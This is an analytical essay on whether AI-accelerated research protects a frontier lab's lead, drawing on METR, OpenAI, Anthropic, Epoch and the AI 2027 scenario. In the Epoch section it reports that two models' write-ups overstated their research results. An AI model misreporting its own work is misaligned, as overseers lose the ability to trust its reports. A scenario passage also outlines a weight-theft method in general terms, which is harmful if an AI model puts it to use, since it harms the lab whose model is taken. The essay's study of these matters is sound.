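None of this shows who would benefit, since several companies could automate their research in the same month. In *AI 2027*, the scenario that Kokotajlo co-wrote, a fictional American company called OpenBrain starts three to nine months ahead of the others. By early 2026 its AI has made its algorithmic progress 50 per cent faster, so a week's work achieves what would otherwise take a week and a half. Better algorithms supply about half of AI progress in the scenario, and more computing power supplies the rest, so overall progress is about 25 per cent faster.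 By January 2027 a new model, which OpenBrain keeps to itself, has tripled the pace of the company's algorithmic progress. Kokotajlo and his co-authors think events could easily unfold up to five times slower or faster.

### What could happen to a six-month lead

Suppose a leader and its rival each make one month of progress per month, and the leader is six months ahead. The leader's AI then doubles the leader's pace.

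If the rival has to build an equally good AI for itself, it gets the speed-up six months after the leader. In those six months the leader makes twelve months of progress at the old pace and the rival makes only six, so the capability gap doubles from six months of progress to twelve. The time lead is still six months, because the rival can now also make twelve months of progress in six. The same is true of Kokotajlo's two cars on the motorway.

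If the leader releases the model after two months and the rival starts using it, the capability gap stays at eight months of progress at the old pace. Both projects now work twice as fast, so the time lead falls to four months. If the rival never gets the speed-up, the leader makes two years of progress in a year while the rival makes one, and the lead grows to eighteen months at the rival's pace.

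| When the rival's pace doubles | Capability gap after a year, in months of progress at the old pace | Time lead after a year |
|---|---|---|
| Same day as the leader's | 6 | 3 months |
| After 2 months | 8 | 4 months |
| After 6 months | 12 | 6 months |
| Never | 18 | 18 months |

In the first three rows, the time lead is the average of the original six-month lead and the rival's delay. It grows only if the delay exceeds six months, but by month six the rival has reached the level at which the leader's own AI took off. Keeping a model secret can therefore preserve the six-month lead in this example, but cannot lengthen it. The lead grows only if the rival cannot use a model as good as the one the leader had, perhaps because it has too few chips.

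### How much faster research had become by late 2026

The best evidence of a speed-up comes from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. Its staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026, studying internal data and interviewing about fifteen employees. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR took no payment but used Anthropic's models free of charge.

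METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Well-specified tasks are those that a program or a language model can grade. Scores on Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025, with a 95 per cent interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other analyses of the benchmarks gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9.

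The estimate fell to 1.4 when METR included other developers' models. Bot Mutiny gives METR's two possible explanations. Anthropic's models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models, in which case the higher figure could be right. Or Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would mean some of the apparent acceleration never happened.

Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) reports that METR tentatively attributes about 80 per cent of the current acceleration to AI and thinks other factors mattered more in late 2025. METR was confident that growth in training compute did not explain the change. It also found no bottleneck holding Anthropic back, according to Chan and Huamani's *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026).

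Outsiders cannot check most of this because Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic described the redactions as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI ...", which implies that it thinks rivals could still learn something useful from how it works.

Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, guesses in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) that doubling the pace of AI progress would take about ten times as much research labour. Capabilities depend on training compute as well as algorithms, so algorithmic progress would have to run perhaps two to three times as fast. Algorithmic progress in turn depends on both researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, labour has to increase by the square of the algorithmic speed-up,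 or four to nine times. Cotra raises this to about ten because faster research also uses up the easy ideas sooner.

Anthropic's staff informally reported a twelvefold gain in productivity, though people are not very reliable judges of their own productivity. Cotra thinks Anthropic probably could not have sped up as much by hiring, however many people it added. If so, a rival without comparable AI could not match that pace by hiring either.

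METR compared Anthropic's pace of research with its own earlier pace, and doubling that pace doesn't help Anthropic gain on a competitor that has also doubled its own. OpenAI has also reported faster research. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) announced that the company had met its goal of building an "automated research intern", a system that carries out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI hopes to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

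OpenAI's second *Research acceleration* report (2026), published in November, estimated that in October the company's agents completed, without help, 46 per cent of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 per cent in March. Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026) reported that the agents succeeded at 79 per cent of checks on training runs but failed 75 per cent of the time at writing inference code, the software that runs a finished model.

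This unevenness limits the overall gain. If AI did half of a researcher's work instantly and could not help with the other half, the researcher would get only twice as much done. OpenAI expects overall progress to grow more slowly than its measures of code and experiments.

As late as October, Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in its progress, even though AI was writing most of its production code, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). About 88 per cent of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. Gemini 4 Argon scored above the company's trend, which Google DeepMind attributed to extra computing power and organisational investment. In an interview published on 29 November, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the laboratory's leaders, called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in recent gains (The News International,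 *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*, 2026).

AI's contribution may have grown between October and the interview, or Kavukcuoglu may have been using a looser standard. I trust the measurements more than the remark, but they cover an earlier period. If Anthropic doubled its pace for a year while Google DeepMind's stayed the same, Anthropic should have gained on Google DeepMind by about a year of progress at the old pace. The result for Gemini 4 Argon suggests one reason the gain might be smaller, since a company can also speed up by buying more chips.

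In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (2026), Epoch AI tested whether models can come up with research ideas themselves. It asked them to invent a training method as good as a recent human one they had not seen, and gave them thousands of dollars' worth of experiments. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 per cent of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2 per cent. Both models' write-ups overstated their results. Two newer models did better, but they already knew of the method and still did not fully solve the task.

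This was one task, and the companies' unreleased models may be better at it, but the result is compatible with METR's. According to Chan and Huamani, METR understood that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training a model, although Anthropic's researchers described signs that it soon might. For now, AI seems to speed up research mostly by carrying out people's ideas, and while that lasts, a rival can still hire the people who have them.

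### Unreleased models as a hidden lead

Progress that looks smooth inside a company can look like a jump to outsiders who see only its released models. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that someone who looked only at Anthropic's public models could see one step up at Claude Mythos and otherwise no change of pace. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, or AI building better AI.) With the internal models included, the step looks more like part of a general acceleration. Adding the latest internal models raised the estimated speed-up from about 1.7 to 1.9.

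The acceleration may also have begun months before outsiders heard of it. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from the company's models of 15 July were low. But METR thinks that those models may already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold, and that the public report understated the acceleration.

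Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for dramatically accelerated progress, which the company meets if it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much. In early November Anthropic said in its stock-market filing that it might soon meet this threshold. Cotra thought it already had. In an amended filing on 10 November, Anthropic acknowledged that it had met the threshold. It based this on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, rather than on what it had observed from current models.

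A model helps its maker even if nobody else knows about it. Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* observed in mid-2026 that only Anthropic's engineers could use Mythos for general work. It expected such early access to become an important advantage for both Anthropic and OpenAI. The two companies had led the field for several years before AI could do much to speed up research. Second Thoughts attributed that lead to the way their success attracted investors, customers and talented staff.

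Companies have begun to publish figures that would make hidden leads easier to see. In November OpenAI released a chart of its models' pretraining loss, a measure of how well a model compresses text after the first stage of training. In December Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, released Anthropic's equivalent in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). Pretraining loss does not cover the later stage of reinforcement learning, so it would have missed most of the gain that made o1 a jump. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes tracking how much AI research AI itself performs and how companies divide their computing power. Those two figures would come closer to showing whether one company's research was pulling ahead.

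### Using the leader's model to catch up

In a short post on the Effective Altruism Forum, Parker Whitfill questions whether self-improvement would protect a lead. He is responding to people such as Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who argue that self-improvement could entrench the American lead over China. In Whitfill's example, OpenAI trains GPT-6, which trains GPT-7, which trains GPT-8. A fast follower could then use GPT-8 to train GPT-9. Whitfill concludes that the follower would be ahead and would have spent far less, because it had not developed GPT-7 or GPT-8.

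This seems too strong, because OpenAI would also be using GPT-8 to build GPT-9, and would have started before it put GPT-8 on sale. The follower would also be using its own code and data instead of OpenAI's. But Whitfill's objection matters even if the follower never overtakes OpenAI. In the six-month example, getting the speed-up early was enough to cut the lead to four months.

Second Thoughts reports that engineers at Google DeepMind preferred Anthropic's Claude to Google's own tools, and that several reportedly threatened to leave if the company made them switch. Anthropic was therefore selling a tool that helped with a competitor's research, though it wasn't the best tool Anthropic had.

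Commenters replied to Whitfill that a leader could keep its best models for internal use and sell weaker general models, very capable but narrow ones, or products that its AI had made. Anthropic did something similar with Claude Mythos Preview, although its stated reason was the danger of cyberattacks. A company that does this gives up sales, and it has to keep withholding its best models because each new release would give rivals another chance to catch up.

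Another reply was that the leader could sell its best model but cap each customer's usage. Automated research may need thousands of copies running for long periods, so a cap could keep a rival from running that many without affecting ordinary customers. But a rival might get around the cap by using many accounts. Whitfill doubted that OpenAI could stop GPT-8 from helping competitors, and asked whether anyone had shown a legal or technical way to do so. Hiding a model's full reasoning, as OpenAI did with o1, makes distillation harder but doesn't stop a customer from asking the model to write research code.

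### Theft

None of these precautions would help if a rival stole the model's weights. A stolen copy could be the leader's best unreleased system, and the thief could run it without limits or supervision. Theft also closes more of the gap than buying access does. In the six-month example, a rival that bought access after two months was still eight months of progress behind, but one that stole the leader's newest model at that point would have an equally good system and no time lag.

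In *AI 2027*, Chinese agents steal OpenBrain's unreleased model in February 2027. OpenBrain's security can stop ordinary criminals but not a determined government. The agents expect to succeed only once, because OpenBrain will tighten its security afterwards, so they first have to decide whether to steal the current model or wait for a better one. They use an insider's credentials to copy the model, which is about 2.5 terabytes, in 25 pieces from different servers. The pieces leave the data centre within minutes, but slowly enough to avoid an obvious spike in network traffic.

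A single theft gives the thief one model but not its successors. Both sides then have to improve the same system, and the side with more computing power has the advantage. In the scenario, China has only about 12 per cent of the world's AI computing power.

### Why chips may decide whether followers keep up

Kaplan wrote in December that algorithmic progress had dominated the growth in model capabilities in recent years. Most of the Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, and public estimates had typically been too high. This is hard to reconcile with the "secret sauce" study, which attributed advances at the frontier mainly to training compute. If outsiders overestimated the newest models' training compute, they may have attributed too much of the progress to it. Kaplan can see the real figures, but only for Anthropic.

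If Kaplan is right, a follower that learned the leader's methods could copy its models without an enormous training run. Discovering the methods takes more computing power, because researchers have to test many ideas that fail. He still calls computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research.

Karthik Tadepalli argues that computing power explains much of Anthropic's speed-up too. METR ruled out growth in training compute, but a company whose AI makes its researchers more productive also has a strong incentive to give them more computing power for experiments. In *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (2026), he uses a model in which

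software progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45

With research compute fixed, doubling the pace of progress takes about 3.5 times as much labour. If research compute also doubles, it takes only twice as much labour. He estimates that AI accounts for less than half of the acceleration, compared with METR's figure of 80 per cent. The exponents are assumptions, though he says his main conclusion does not depend on this formula.

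The same formula shows why access to a model may not be enough for a follower. In the example of the six-month lead, suppose the leader doubled its pace by doubling both labour and research compute. Its rival gets the model after two months, which doubles its labour, but without more chips its pace rises by only 46 per cent. After a year the rival is about nine months behind and still losing ground, whereas with enough chips it would have been four months behind. Even if it had drawn level at month two by stealing the leader's newest model, it would be almost four months behind again by the end of the year.

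Chips were scarce in 2026. Second Thoughts reports that the world's AI computing capacity was doubling every seven months but that demand was growing even faster. The shortage affected leaders as well as followers. Anthropic was tightening its customers' usage limits, and OpenAI had, by one estimate, twice as much future data-centre capacity under contract as Anthropic. Companies can also transfer computing power to each other. Elon Musk's xAI could not fully use its Colossus 1 data centre, so it was handing the centre over to Anthropic.

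The shortage is worst for Chinese developers, because export controls restrict both the chips they can train on and the number of copies of a model they can run afterwards. It would hold Google back much less. Second Thoughts wrote in mid-2026 that Google was failing to keep pace with OpenAI and Anthropic, but Google had almost as much AI chip capacity as Microsoft and Amazon combined. If a rival built an AI that doubled the pace of research, Google would have the chips to run a similar one as soon as it could build, buy or copy it.
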